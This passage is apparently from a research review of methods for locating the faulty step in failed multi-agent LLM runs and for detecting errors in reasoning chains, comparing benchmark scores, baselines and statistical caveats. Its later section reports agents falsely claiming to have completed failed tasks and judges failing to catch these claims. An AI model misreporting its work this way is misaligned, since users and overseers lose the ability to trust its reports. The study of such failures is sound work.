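AgenTracer-8B's results are closer to those of large models than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports a lead of up to 18.18% over Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. In the quoted step scores, AgenTracer-8B is 11 to 14 points ahead of Gemini, but its lead over Claude is only one of the 58 Magentic-One runs, and Claude is slightly ahead on generated runs.

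The paper also reports that feedback from AgenTracer-8B improved the performance of two agent systems, MetaGPT and MaAS, by 4.8–14.2%. MetaGPT divides a software project among agents with different roles, and MaAS assembles a team of agents automatically. The improvement doesn't by itself show that locating the right step mattered. *ReCast* notes that AgenTracer-8B is not publicly available, so other researchers can only copy its published scores.

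### FALAT: searching along dependencies

Rafi and colleagues start from the problem that a step may look wrong only because it relies on an earlier mistake. Their method, FALAT, has four stages, which would work roughly like this on the invented run about company revenue:

1. The judge writes down how the task should go, using the question, the agents' roles, their tools and the wrong final answer, but none of the steps in between. It would expect the Reader to take both figures from the report and the Checker to compare them with it. Next, it summarizes the run at three levels of detail and marks suspect steps, perhaps 2, 4, 5, 6 and 7.
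2. The judge labels how these steps relate to one another. Nothing uses the slip about June at step 2, so that step is a dead end and drops out. Step 5 merely follows from the misread figure at step 4, so the blame moves back to step 4.
3. The judge keeps at most three candidates. For each one, it asks whether the step introduced the error and whether correcting it would lead to the right answer, then picks the earliest step that passes.
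4. The judge compares its choice with the two steps on either side, arguing for and against each, and may switch to one of them.

The judge never re-runs anything, so its answer to the third-stage question is a prediction. It probably works without the reference answer, since the first-stage prompt omits it and Rafi and colleagues write that FALAT needs no "oracle guidance".

FALAT's headline scores are 46.0% on generated runs, using MiniMax 2.5, and 29.1% on Magentic-One runs, using DeepSeek V3.2. Neither model reached both scores. Claude Sonnet 4 alone scored 38.8% and 18.9%, but FALAT's scores come from a different method and different models, so the comparison can't show what the search contributes. The 29.1% doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 58, so it may be an average or come from fewer runs.

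A better comparison is with CHIEF, an earlier method that builds a causal graph from the log, because Rafi and colleagues ran both methods on the same three models. FALAT was more accurate than CHIEF by 8 to 15 points on generated runs and by 8 to 19 points on Magentic-One runs. This is good evidence that FALAT improves on CHIEF, but the researchers did not test the same models with a plain prompt.

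Rafi and colleagues also argue that when FALAT misses the gold step, it usually picks one nearby. On Magentic-One runs, FALAT came within five steps of the gold step 43.1% to 53.4% of the time, depending on the model. GPT-4o with the original all-at-once procedure did so 43.1% of the time, and random guessing could reach nearly 46%. These results are therefore weak evidence that FALAT leads a developer to the right part of a long run.

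### SDBL: narrowing the scope first

Sun and colleagues divide the task into two stages. The judge first makes a short list of suspect steps, called the *scope*. It then rereads the whole log, with a note to pay special attention to these steps, and names one step, which can be outside the scope.

The scope, the list of suspect steps from which the judge chooses, was built in two ways. The stepwise version follows the step-by-step procedure but continues past the first suspected mistake until the list is full. The other version looks for two patterns that often accompany failures: an agent acting outside its role (*overstep*) or repeating a similar command (*loop*). In one Magentic-One run, a file-reading agent ended the task, which only the Orchestrator was supposed to do. The overstep rule put this action, at step 32, on the list, and the judge chose it, as the experts had. The all-at-once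 judge had chosen step 11.

As a control, Sun and colleagues also filled the scope with random steps. The table shows GPT-4o's step accuracy in percent when it was not given the reference answer. The all-at-once scores come from the original Who&When paper.

| Method | Generated | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| Random scope | 31.8 | 14.8 |
| Stepwise scope | 32.5 | 25.9 |
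| Scope from the two patterns | 33.3 | 27.8 |

On generated runs, a random scope produces nearly all of the improvement, and the best scope finds only two more of the 126 gold steps. Something in the new prompt other than the choice of steps must have helped, possibly the step numbers, as in Ma and colleagues' test. A numbered list may help a judge keep track of where it is in the run even if the steps are chosen at random.

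The scope matters more on Magentic-One runs, where choosing it with the two patterns gives 15 correct answers out of 54, compared with 8 for a random scope. Without the loop rule, the number falls to 7. The five-step scope contains the gold step in only 42.6% of the runs, so in most of them the judge is directed to steps that don't include it. The method uses about 24,700 tokens per run, compared with 17,100 for all-at-once and 111,300 for the stepwise version.

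### SOAP: scoring steps from activations

SOAP passes the run through a small open model, such as Qwen3.5-9B, which doesn't have to be the model behind the agents. For each step t, it averages the model's activations over the text of the step, which gives a vector v_t. It also computes such vectors for a reference set of failed runs and finds the main directions in which they point, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. It then selects a band C of consecutive directions and calculates a base score:

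q(v_t) = average over the directions c in C of (projection of v_t onto c)²

S(t) = 1/q(v_t)

Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so these directions mainly describe ordinary steps. A step that fits them poorly gets a high score.

The strangest step may be a late consequence of the mistake, such as a string of error messages. SOAP therefore passes some of each step's score back to the earlier steps on which it relied. It estimates this reliance from *attention*, the weights that determine how much a model uses each earlier piece of text when it processes a later one. If w(i, t) is the share of step t's attention to earlier steps that goes to step i, then:

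B(i) = [sum over t > i of w(i, t) × S(t)] / [sum over t > i of w(i, t)]

final score of step i = S(i) + γB(i), with γ between 0 and 1

In the invented run, suppose the base scores are 6 for the misread figure at step 4, 3 for the Analyst's calculation at step 5 and 7 for the final answer at step 8. The base scores alone would select step 8. Suppose also that step 5 directs 80% of its attention to step 4, step 8 directs 50% there, and no other step draws on step 4. With γ = 0.6:

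B(4) = (0.8 × 3 + 0.5 × 7)/(0.8 + 0.5) = 4.5

final score of step 4 = 6 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 8.7

Step 8 has no later steps and stays at 7, so step 4 overtakes it.

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* compares SOAP with several judges on half of the runs and averages the results over three random splits. The table gives step accuracy in percent, with and without the reference answer. ErrorProbe, in which one part of the system checks another's diagnosis, scores highest on generated runs.

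| Method | Model | Generated, without | Generated, with | Magentic-One, without | Magentic-One, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | GPT-4o | 14.8 | 15.9 | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| All-at-once | GPT-5 | 18.5 | 18.0 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| Step-by-step | GPT-5 | 24.3 | 28.0 | 18.4 | 24.1 |
| Binary search | GPT-5 | 41.8 | 47.1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| ErrorProbe | GPT-5 | 49.2 | 53.4 | 16.1 | 17.2 |
| SOAP | Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6 | 43.4 | 34.5 | 34.5 |

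The paper concludes that the judge's ability, rather than the procedure, determines these methods' accuracy. The table suggests that the procedure matters too, because GPT-5's score on generated runs ranges from 18.5% to 49.2% depending on the procedure. GPT-5's all-at-once results are probably poor because the researchers used the original Who&When code, whose prompt doesn't number the steps.

SOAP takes less than a second per run, compared with about six seconds for ErrorProbe on the same 9B model. But it depends on labels more than its description suggests. Although the reference runs need no step labels, the researchers chose the layer, the band of directions, γ and other settings by their accuracy on labelled runs, about 25 generated and 12 from Magentic-One. When they replaced the reference directions with random ones and chose the settings again the same way, the method still scored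 33.3% and 25.3%.

It is also unclear what SOAP detects. A rule that always names the longest step is right in 19.5% of the Magentic-One test runs, which is better than GPT-5's all-at-once or step-by-step scores without the reference answer. SOAP does much better than this rule, but its base score on Magentic-One runs fell from 33.3% to 16.1% when the researchers scaled all the activation vectors to the same size and kept the other settings. This suggests that on long runs, much of the signal comes from the size of the activations, and nobody has shown how that size relates to mistakes.

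Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, use a different internal signal. They compare the probability of an agent's action a in situation s under a model that has had reinforcement learning with its probability under an earlier version of the same model:

progress advantage = β log[π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)]

Here β is a positive constant. A low score suggests that training made the model less inclined to act this way, so the method picks the lowest-scoring step. Its reported results on Magentic-One runs are close to AgenTracer's, and it needs no training for the task. However, these results use whichever way of combining the scores worked best for each application, which may make the method look better than it is.

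### Context length, causal structure or training

If long context were the main obstacle, methods that narrow the judge's attention should help most on long runs. SDBL fits this prediction, since its scope clearly beats a random one only on the longer Magentic-One runs. But FALAT's layered summaries help about as much on short runs. With GPT-5.4-Mini as the judge, removing them lowered accuracy by about a quarter on both kinds of run, from 42.0% to 31.7% on generated runs, which have at most ten steps, and from 22.2% to 17.2% on Magentic-One runs. The summaries must therefore help in some way other than shortening the text, perhaps by making the judge describe each step before blaming one.

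Adding causal structure brought only modest gains in the ablations, although its absence would explain why judges blame late symptoms. Without labels for the relations between steps, FALAT lost 4.7 points on generated runs and 3.4 points, or about two runs, on Magentic-One. In SOAP, passing scores back through attention raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% on generated runs, but only from 33.3% to 34.5% on Magentic-One runs. The gain on generated runs depended on letting each step pass its score to only one earlier step. When each step passed its score to all earlier steps, accuracy was 40.2%, the same as when the researchers ignored attention and weighted every later step equally.

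*ReCast* trains a scorer on a model's activations. Replacing the part that reads the whole run with one that scores each step separately lowered accuracy on Who&When from 41.6% to 40.5%, or about two runs. The activations already reflect earlier steps, so this small drop doesn't prove that dependencies between steps are irrelevant. But if tracing those dependencies were the main difficulty, explicit tracing should help most on long runs, where a mistake can travel furthest, and so far it hasn't.

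Training appears to have the largest effect, judging by the gap between Qwen3-8B and AgenTracer-8B. But a model can learn a benchmark's labelling habits without getting better at diagnosis. The SOAP researchers trained a simple classifier on the roughly 25 labelled generated runs, and it found 43.9% of the gold steps in the test runs. So few examples can hardly teach general debugging skill, but they could teach which kinds of steps the experts tended to blame. Even always naming the second step is right in 26% of generated runs.

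The evidence favours lack of training over the other two explanations, though some of the apparent skill may be familiarity with the labels. Prompt design also explains more than any of these papers suggest, given how much GPT-4o improved with numbered steps and with a random scope.

### A small test set, used many times

There are 58 Magentic-One runs, so each one changes a method's score by 1.7 percentage points. A method that finds the gold step in 17 of them scores 29%, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 42%. That range includes the scores of SDBL, FALAT and ReCast, so the data can't establish which is best on long runs.

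Testing many methods on the same runs makes the top score even less reliable. If twenty methods each had a 25% chance of finding any given gold step, and their errors were independent, the best would score about 35% on these runs on average. Who&When also has no separate set for tuning. Sun and colleagues tried four scope sizes on Magentic-One runs and reported the best. The logs and labels have been public since 2025, so newer models may also have seen them in training.

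High scores on other benchmarks often don't carry over to Who&When. The table shows step accuracy in percent for three trained methods tested in *ReCast*. For AFTraj and Who&When Pro, each method was trained on other runs from the same benchmark. Who&When has only test runs, so this wasn't possible there.

| Method | AFTraj | Who&When Pro | Who&When, generated | Who&When, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
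| StepFinder | 73.8 | 69.8 | 22.9 | 19.0 |
| ASCon | 83.0 | 82.7 | 26.3 | 21.8 |
| ReCast | 84.1 | 91.4 | 45.4 | 33.3 |

ReCast and ASCon are almost equal on AFTraj but 19 points apart on Who&When's generated runs. All of the errors in Who&When Pro and most of those in AFTraj are planted, so the methods may be using shortcuts like the one Xu and Gao found. On TraceElephant's natural failures, ReCast found 35.7% of the gold steps in CaptainAgent runs and 27.0% in Magentic-One runs.

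Even the ranking of simple procedures can reverse from one benchmark to another. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* reports that, with Qwen3.5-9B as the judge, binary search found 2.7% of gold steps in Who&When's generated runs, the worst result of any method tested with that model. On CORRECT-Error, a benchmark of 2,226 mostly short runs, it found 59.9%, second only to SOAP. Developers who pick a method from a published ranking should therefore first try it on some labelled failures from their own system.

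## Whether models notice and locate errors in their own reasoning

Agent runs are hard to diagnose partly because logs leave out what the agents read and experts disagree about which step to blame. A *reasoning chain*, the series of steps a model writes while working out an answer, has fewer of these problems. The whole chain is visible, and the first wrong step is a natural target. Here is an invented chain for the price of 12 boxes of 8 pens plus 5 loose pens, at £2 per pen:

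| Step | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12 boxes of 8 make 96 pens |
| 2 | Adding the 5 loose pens makes 111 (it should be 101) |
| 3 | 111 pens at £2 each cost £222 |
| 4 | The answer is £222 |

A model that checks this chain might miss the error and accept the answer. It might detect that £222 is wrong but attribute the error to step 3, where the arithmetic is sound. Or it might catch the mistake in someone else's chain but miss the same mistake in its own. These failures have different remedies, though researchers often describe them all as failures of self-correction. Prompting a model to look for errors is enough if it finds them whenever it looks, but would not help a model that picks the wrong step.

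### Early tests of self-correction

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues reported that models struggle to find and fix reasoning errors without outside feedback. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues write in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) that attempts at self-correction often turn right answers into wrong ones, and that some methods that seemed to work had used the reference answer to decide when to stop. Using the reference answer this way can raise accuracy even if the model never notices an error. For example, if a model has a 60% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, retrying only the wrong answers once raises accuracy to 84%.

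Tyen and colleagues treated finding a mistake and correcting it as separate problems. Their dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, has 2,186 reasoning chains written by Google's PaLM 2. The tasks are sorting words, tracking objects as people swap them, logical deduction, arithmetic, and completing sequences of brackets. For the first four, at least three annotators read each chain and stopped at the first wrong step. They agreed nearly perfectly (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.98 or higher), much more than annotators did in TraceElephant. A program labelled most of the bracket chains.

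Tyen and colleagues chose these tasks because mistakes in them are unambiguous. This isn't true of all reasoning, and *The Answer Is Not the Argument* reports disputes over physics and mathematics.

The models had to name the first wrong step or answer that there was no mistake. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. In the "one answer" condition, the model reads the whole chain and responds once. In the others, it judges each step separately, either with just a yes or no or after writing out some reasoning. The "always no mistake" column, calculated from the published counts, shows what a model would score by accepting every chain.

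| Task | Average steps | Always "no mistake" | GPT-3.5, one answer | GPT-4, yes/no per step | GPT-4, reasoning per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 44.3 | 34.0 |
| Tracking objects | 5.4 | 13.3 | 10.1 | 65.3 | 90.7 |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 67.7 | 10.3 |
| Arithmetic | 5.0 | 20.7 | 20.0 | 42.7 | 41.0 |
| Brackets | 24.5 | 7.9 | 8.8 | 44.3 | 41.0 |
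| Mean | – | 11.1 | 10.4 | 52.9 | 43.4 |

When Tyen and colleagues tested whether models could find mistakes in chains of reasoning, GPT-4 had the best overall score, 52.9%. They conclude that models can't reliably find mistakes, but the scores don't separate failing to notice an error from placing it at the wrong step. GPT-3.5 scored almost the same as it would have by accepting every chain as correct, which suggests that it mostly failed to notice that anything was wrong.

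Asking GPT-4 to reason about each step improved its score on tracking objects but sharply lowered it on logical deduction. On logical deduction, its F1 score for telling right answers from wrong ones fell from 83 to 24, when flagging every chain would have scored 78. The extra reasoning must have led GPT-4 to accept many faulty chains. Tyen and colleagues suggest that more elaborate checking gives a model more chances to raise a false alarm, and accuracy on chains without mistakes did fall. But false alarms can't explain the logical deduction result, because 294 of that task's 300 chains contain a mistake.

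GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 checked another model's chains, and only PaLM 2 checked its own. PaLM 2's best average accuracy was 24.7%, compared with 14.8% for GPT-3.5, but the models differ in ability, so the comparison can't show whether either would overlook more errors in its own work.

Small models can do better than the weaker models did on BIG-Bench Mistake. In Naagarajan and Streif's audit, Qwen2.5-7B clearly beat the positional rules on ProcessBench's mathematics solutions, although those problems differ too much from BIG-Bench Mistake's for a direct comparison with GPT-4's 2023 scores.

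### Correcting an error at a known location

To test correction separately, Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the location of the first mistake in its own chain. They kept the steps before the mistake and had the model rewrite the faulty step, up to eight times, until the new version differed from the old one. The model then finished the chain. As a control, they did the same from a randomly chosen location. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers that became right and of right answers that became wrong.

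| Task | Fixed, true location | Fixed, random location | Spoiled, true location | Spoiled, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 15.6 |
| Tracking objects | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| Brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 15.9 |

Knowing the mistake's location clearly helped, but on four of the five tasks a random location produced about half of the improvement or slightly more. Some random guesses would have landed on the mistake or an earlier step, and trying again sometimes succeeds anyway. The figures for correct answers that became wrong are rough because most tasks had only 45 chains with correct answers.

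Whether the method is worth using depends on how accurate the model already is. Tyen and colleagues calculate that on an object-tracking task, a model with 50% accuracy would improve to 68.6%, while one with 99% accuracy would fall to 92.8%. A chain of reasoning can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer, and rewriting it can make that answer wrong.

In simulations, the method was useful on most tasks when the locator was right about 60–70% of the time. Tyen and colleagues trained a smaller version of PaLM 2 to find mistakes in four tasks and tested it on a fifth, holding out each task in turn. It beat a larger version without this training on four of the five tasks, by 4 to 23 points, but its best score was 37.7%.

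Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, find it unsurprising that a model can continue correctly from a sound beginning, since this takes the same ability as solving the problem. PaLM 2 received no explanation of the error and didn't have to give one. The experiment shows that a retry works better when the error's location is known, but it provides little evidence that the model understood the error.

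### Locating errors in a model's own chain

Samanta and colleagues tested whether models can locate their own errors. Their method, Thought-ICS, has the model write one complete thought at a time, such as a single calculation or deduction. If the final answer is wrong, the same model reads the numbered thoughts and names the first faulty one. The program deletes that thought and everything after it, and the model continues from what remains.

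In the pen example, if the model locates the error at step 2, the deletion leaves only step 1, which is correct, and the next attempt can succeed. If it picks step 3, the wrong total of 111 remains and will probably lead to £222 again. If it picks step 1, the location is wrong, but the deletion still removes the mistake. Samanta and colleagues therefore count a location as *clean* if it is at or before the first real error.

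One study tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on six sets of questions in mathematics, science and common-sense reasoning. When the models wrote their reasoning as separate thoughts, 60–80% of the error locations they gave were clean, compared with only 30–45% when they wrote an ordinary continuous chain and had to quote the faulty passage. A retry from a clean location was two to four times as likely to succeed as one from a later point.

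A clean location is much easier to find than an exact one. If the first error is in the sixth of ten steps, a random guess is clean 60% of the time, and blaming the first step is always clean. The larger models' answers clustered around the exact location, so they were not simply blaming early steps. The small models more often blamed a step that was too late.

Three other models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini), rather than people, located the real errors. All three chose the same thought 51% of the time and came within one thought of each other 74% of the time. When they disagreed, Samanta and colleagues used the earliest choice. For continuous chains, the three models agreed only 58% of the time, even with a tolerance of 10% of the chain's length.

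Part of the gap may arise because a chain has far fewer numbered thoughts than passages that could be quoted, which makes an exact match easier. But separate thoughts also improved the final answers more, and that measure doesn't depend on how error locations are scored. When the program was given labels showing which answers were wrong, Thought-ICS raised accuracy by 20–40% over ordinary chains. Retrying only wrong answers would raise accuracy by itself, but the continuous chains were also retried only when wrong, and they gained less.

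*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, uses self-localization in training. After failing a problem, the model identifies its first faulty thought and makes four new attempts from just before it. Training reinforces the more successful ones. On programming problems, OLMo-3-7B learned two to three times as fast with this method as with restarts from random steps.

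Restarting where the model chose worked better than restarting at random, which suggests that the model's choices contain useful information. However, those choices were concentrated in the early middle of the chain, while the random restarts were spread evenly, so a rule that always restarts about a third of the way through, without reading the chain, might have achieved some of the same benefit. Positional baselines reveal the same problem in agent benchmarks.

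Samanta and colleagues also compared the trained 7B model's choices with those of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The chains averaged about 17 thoughts. Roughly half of the 7B model's choices were at or before the step Opus chose. At least one of the four new attempts succeeded in 28.7% of those cases, compared with 16.3% when the 7B model chose a later step. The difference suggests that Opus's choices are informative, though they aren't necessarily correct.

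In agent runs, too, recent models still often misplace errors. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 named the gold step in 45.2% of Who&When's generated runs, and that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 did so in 45–50%. All three models were reading other agents' work. Dividing the text into thoughts can't be the whole remedy for agent runs, because their logs are already divided into steps. Nobody in these studies asked an agent to locate the failure in its own long, tool-using run, so the evidence on self-localization comes only from reasoning chains, including some for writing programs.

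### Deciding whether an answer is wrong

Thought-ICS works well when a program tells the model that its answer is wrong. Without that help, the model must first decide whether to look for an error. Samanta and colleagues found that models flagged 68.3% of their wrong answers and correctly accepted 66.9% of their right ones. Revision then corrected 6.2% of the initially wrong answers and made 10.9% of the initially right ones wrong. At those rates, revision would improve overall accuracy only if the model initially got less than 36% of its answers right.

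Asking more times did not solve this. Samanta and colleagues had the model check each answer nine times and tried different rules for acting on the results:

| When to revise | Wrong answers flagged (%) | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers fixed (%) | Right answers spoiled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single check finds an error | 68.3 | 66.9 | 6.2 | 10.9 |
| Any of nine checks finds one | 94.6 | 30.9 | 8.1 | 21.4 |
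| Most of the nine find one | 70.2 | 69.9 | 6.3 | 12.7 |
| All nine find one | 34.7 | 94.6 | 3.5 | 6.0 |

A stricter rule protected right answers but let more wrong ones through. Repeated checks can average out random slips, but they don't help if the model keeps making the same misjudgment.

Sometimes a model flagged its answer as wrong and then couldn't find a faulty step. In runs that ended this way, the model had spoiled 51.3% of its right answers and fixed only 2.0% of its wrong ones. This suggests that many of the flags were false alarms, and that failing to find a specific mistake can be a useful sign that there isn't one. Samanta and colleagues restored the original answer in these cases and when the model reached the limit on revisions without accepting an answer. With this safeguard, the method fixed more answers than it spoiled and beat two earlier self-correction methods on seven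 of the eight models.

### Noticing that an agent run has failed

Researchers usually measure failure detection in agent runs by *AUROC*, the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one. A perfect method scores 1 and random scoring gives 0.5. A score well below 0.5 means the method usually gives the successful run the higher failure score.

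Naagarajan and Streif asked the open model Mistral-24B whether each of SILENT-Bench's 660 customer-service runs had failed, and it called 99% of them failures. Because 596 of the runs had failed, that rate alone doesn't show whether the model could tell failed runs from successful ones. But the probability of failure it assigned to each run ranked the runs no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.433 (95% confidence interval 0.358 to 0.501). Using the number of steps in each run instead gave an AUROC of 0.716.

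Naagarajan and Streif point out that successful and failed runs can end with the same polite hand-off to a human. A judge might recognize every visible mistake and still lack the information to tell what final database state the task required. Their own detector, which uses the agent's internal activations, did better than the judge with a score of 0.787, but it scored only 0.624 on runs with no tool errors.

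The agents' own reports test more directly whether they notice their failures. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 1,730 failed customer-service runs by eight models from the τ²-bench leaderboard. In 36% of them, the agent's last message claimed to have completed the task, which Advani calls *false success*. In 44%, the agent either handed the customer to someone else or admitted that it had not finished, and the remaining messages were unclear. Advani used word patterns to label the messages, and a human check of 200 messages agreed with 91.5% of their labels.

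The share of failures that included a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Although Qwen3-Max-Thinking is a reasoning model, it tended to use its reasoning to justify why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. Only 3% of failures in the telecom domain included a false claim. The simulated customer could check the result in that domain, so the low rate may show the value of independent checks. But only one domain worked this way, and it may differ from the rest in other ways.

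Advani found the same problem among coding agents in AppWorld, a set of tasks involving everyday apps. Before finishing, these agents record whether they succeeded. In 1,879 failed runs with such a record, the agents reported success 75.8% of the time. This figure excludes two agent designs that always report success. The rate fell from 88% on the easiest tasks to 70% on the hardest. A false report doesn't prove that the agent overlooked its failure, but it does mean that the agent's self-report can't be trusted.

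Other models were poor at catching these false claims. Advani tested five judges on a sample of τ²-bench runs, with instructions that ranged from a simple question to a checklist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best at telling false success from real success, with an AUROC of 0.640 when the agent's last message was removed. When given the full task specification instead, it scored 0.632.

The judges do almost as badly without the closing message. Removing it raises the score of four of the five judges, but by 0.08 at most. Confident closing messages therefore can't be the main cause of the judges' failure, although Advani attributes the failure to judges taking these messages as evidence of success.

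Advani also reports an AUROC of at most 0.54 for the judges on AppWorld, but this figure does not measure failure detection. The test contained no successful runs, only 100 false successes and 100 failures that the agents had admitted. A judge that gave every run the same high failure score would have detected every failure and still scored 0.5.

A simple classifier based on words and short phrases did better on τ²-bench, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. It needs labelled examples, and its score fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or vice versa. Advani recommends such classifiers for choosing which runs a person should review. In the published results, they catch 72% of false successes when they flag 10% of runs, compared with 13% for the best judge.

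That comparison exaggerates the difference. The reported precision figures imply that about 7% of the classifier's test runs were false successes, compared with about 45% of the judge's. If 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of all runs can catch at most 22% of them. The difference in AUROC is better evidence that the classifier is more useful, at least in a domain where it has training examples.

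Zhao and colleagues tested statistical detectors on two sets of agent runs. The detectors' AUROC ranged from 0.319 to 0.850 on coding runs from SWE-Gym and from 0.490 to 0.665 on customer-service runs from τ-bench. An unstable method reached the 0.850 from one random starting point, and the best supervised method scored 0.828. These results don't measure whether language-model judges notice failures, because the judges in CatchBench only had to locate them.

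A detector can learn a lot about whether a run failed from its length alone. Failed SWE-Gym runs tend to be shorter than successful ones. Adding information about dependencies between steps raised AUROC by 0.147 over a detector that assumed a linear effect of length. The change was −0.005, too small to distinguish from zero, over a detector that allowed a curved relationship. In SILENT-Bench, failed airline runs were longer than successful ones, so a length rule that works for one agent may mispredict failures for another.

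Some of the early warnings in CatchBench also depend on length. Given the first quarter of a SWE-Gym run, a detector that used only length scored 0.794. But researchers can identify the first quarter only after the run has ended, and its length largely reveals the length of the whole run, which a monitor watching a live run wouldn't know.

### The same error in the model's own turn

None of these results shows that models excuse their own errors. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested for such leniency by placing the same wrong reasoning either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The model then continued, and Tsui recorded whether it reached the right answer. The *blind spot* compares the two success rates:

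blind spot = 1 − (success rate after its own error)/(success rate after the user's error)

A model's blind spot is the share of its successes that it loses when an error is in its own reply rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% of the time when it is the model's own has a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 open models, none of them reasoning models, was 64.5%, which is not the share of their errors that they missed. The problems ranged from trivial sums to hard mathematics.

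Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models could often correct the error but did not start to. Tsui attributes this to training data, because ordinary fine-tuning examples rarely contain words that introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while examples from reasoning models contain many. Training on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. This suggests that newer reasoning models may be less prone to it, although their training also differs in other ways.

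The experiment does not quite show that models favor their own work because, as Tsui acknowledges, its design can't separate who made the error from where it appears in the conversation. A model given a wrong answer in a user's message has to write a fresh reply and may treat the message as a request for comment. When the error is in its own reply, the model is in the middle of an explanation and nobody has asked it to check anything, so it could tend to continue what it has started even without any bias towards itself.

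The planted errors were also ones that the models could often correct. Tsui separately collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, then showed them to the models as if they were a user's. The models caught only 4.3–10.8%. The rest may involve things that a model doesn't know or can't work out, so attributing the errors to a user wouldn't help. Even the errors they caught are hard to interpret, because answering a new message also gives a model a second chance at the problem.

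Tsui's test covers short chains, and none of these studies includes an equivalent test for agents. An agent's earlier actions appear in its own turns, so it might carry on from a mistake in the same way. But tool results arrive between those turns, and an unexpected result may prompt it to check. Judges that had no part in the run often miss an agent's failures too, so the agent could miss them without being lenient towards itself.
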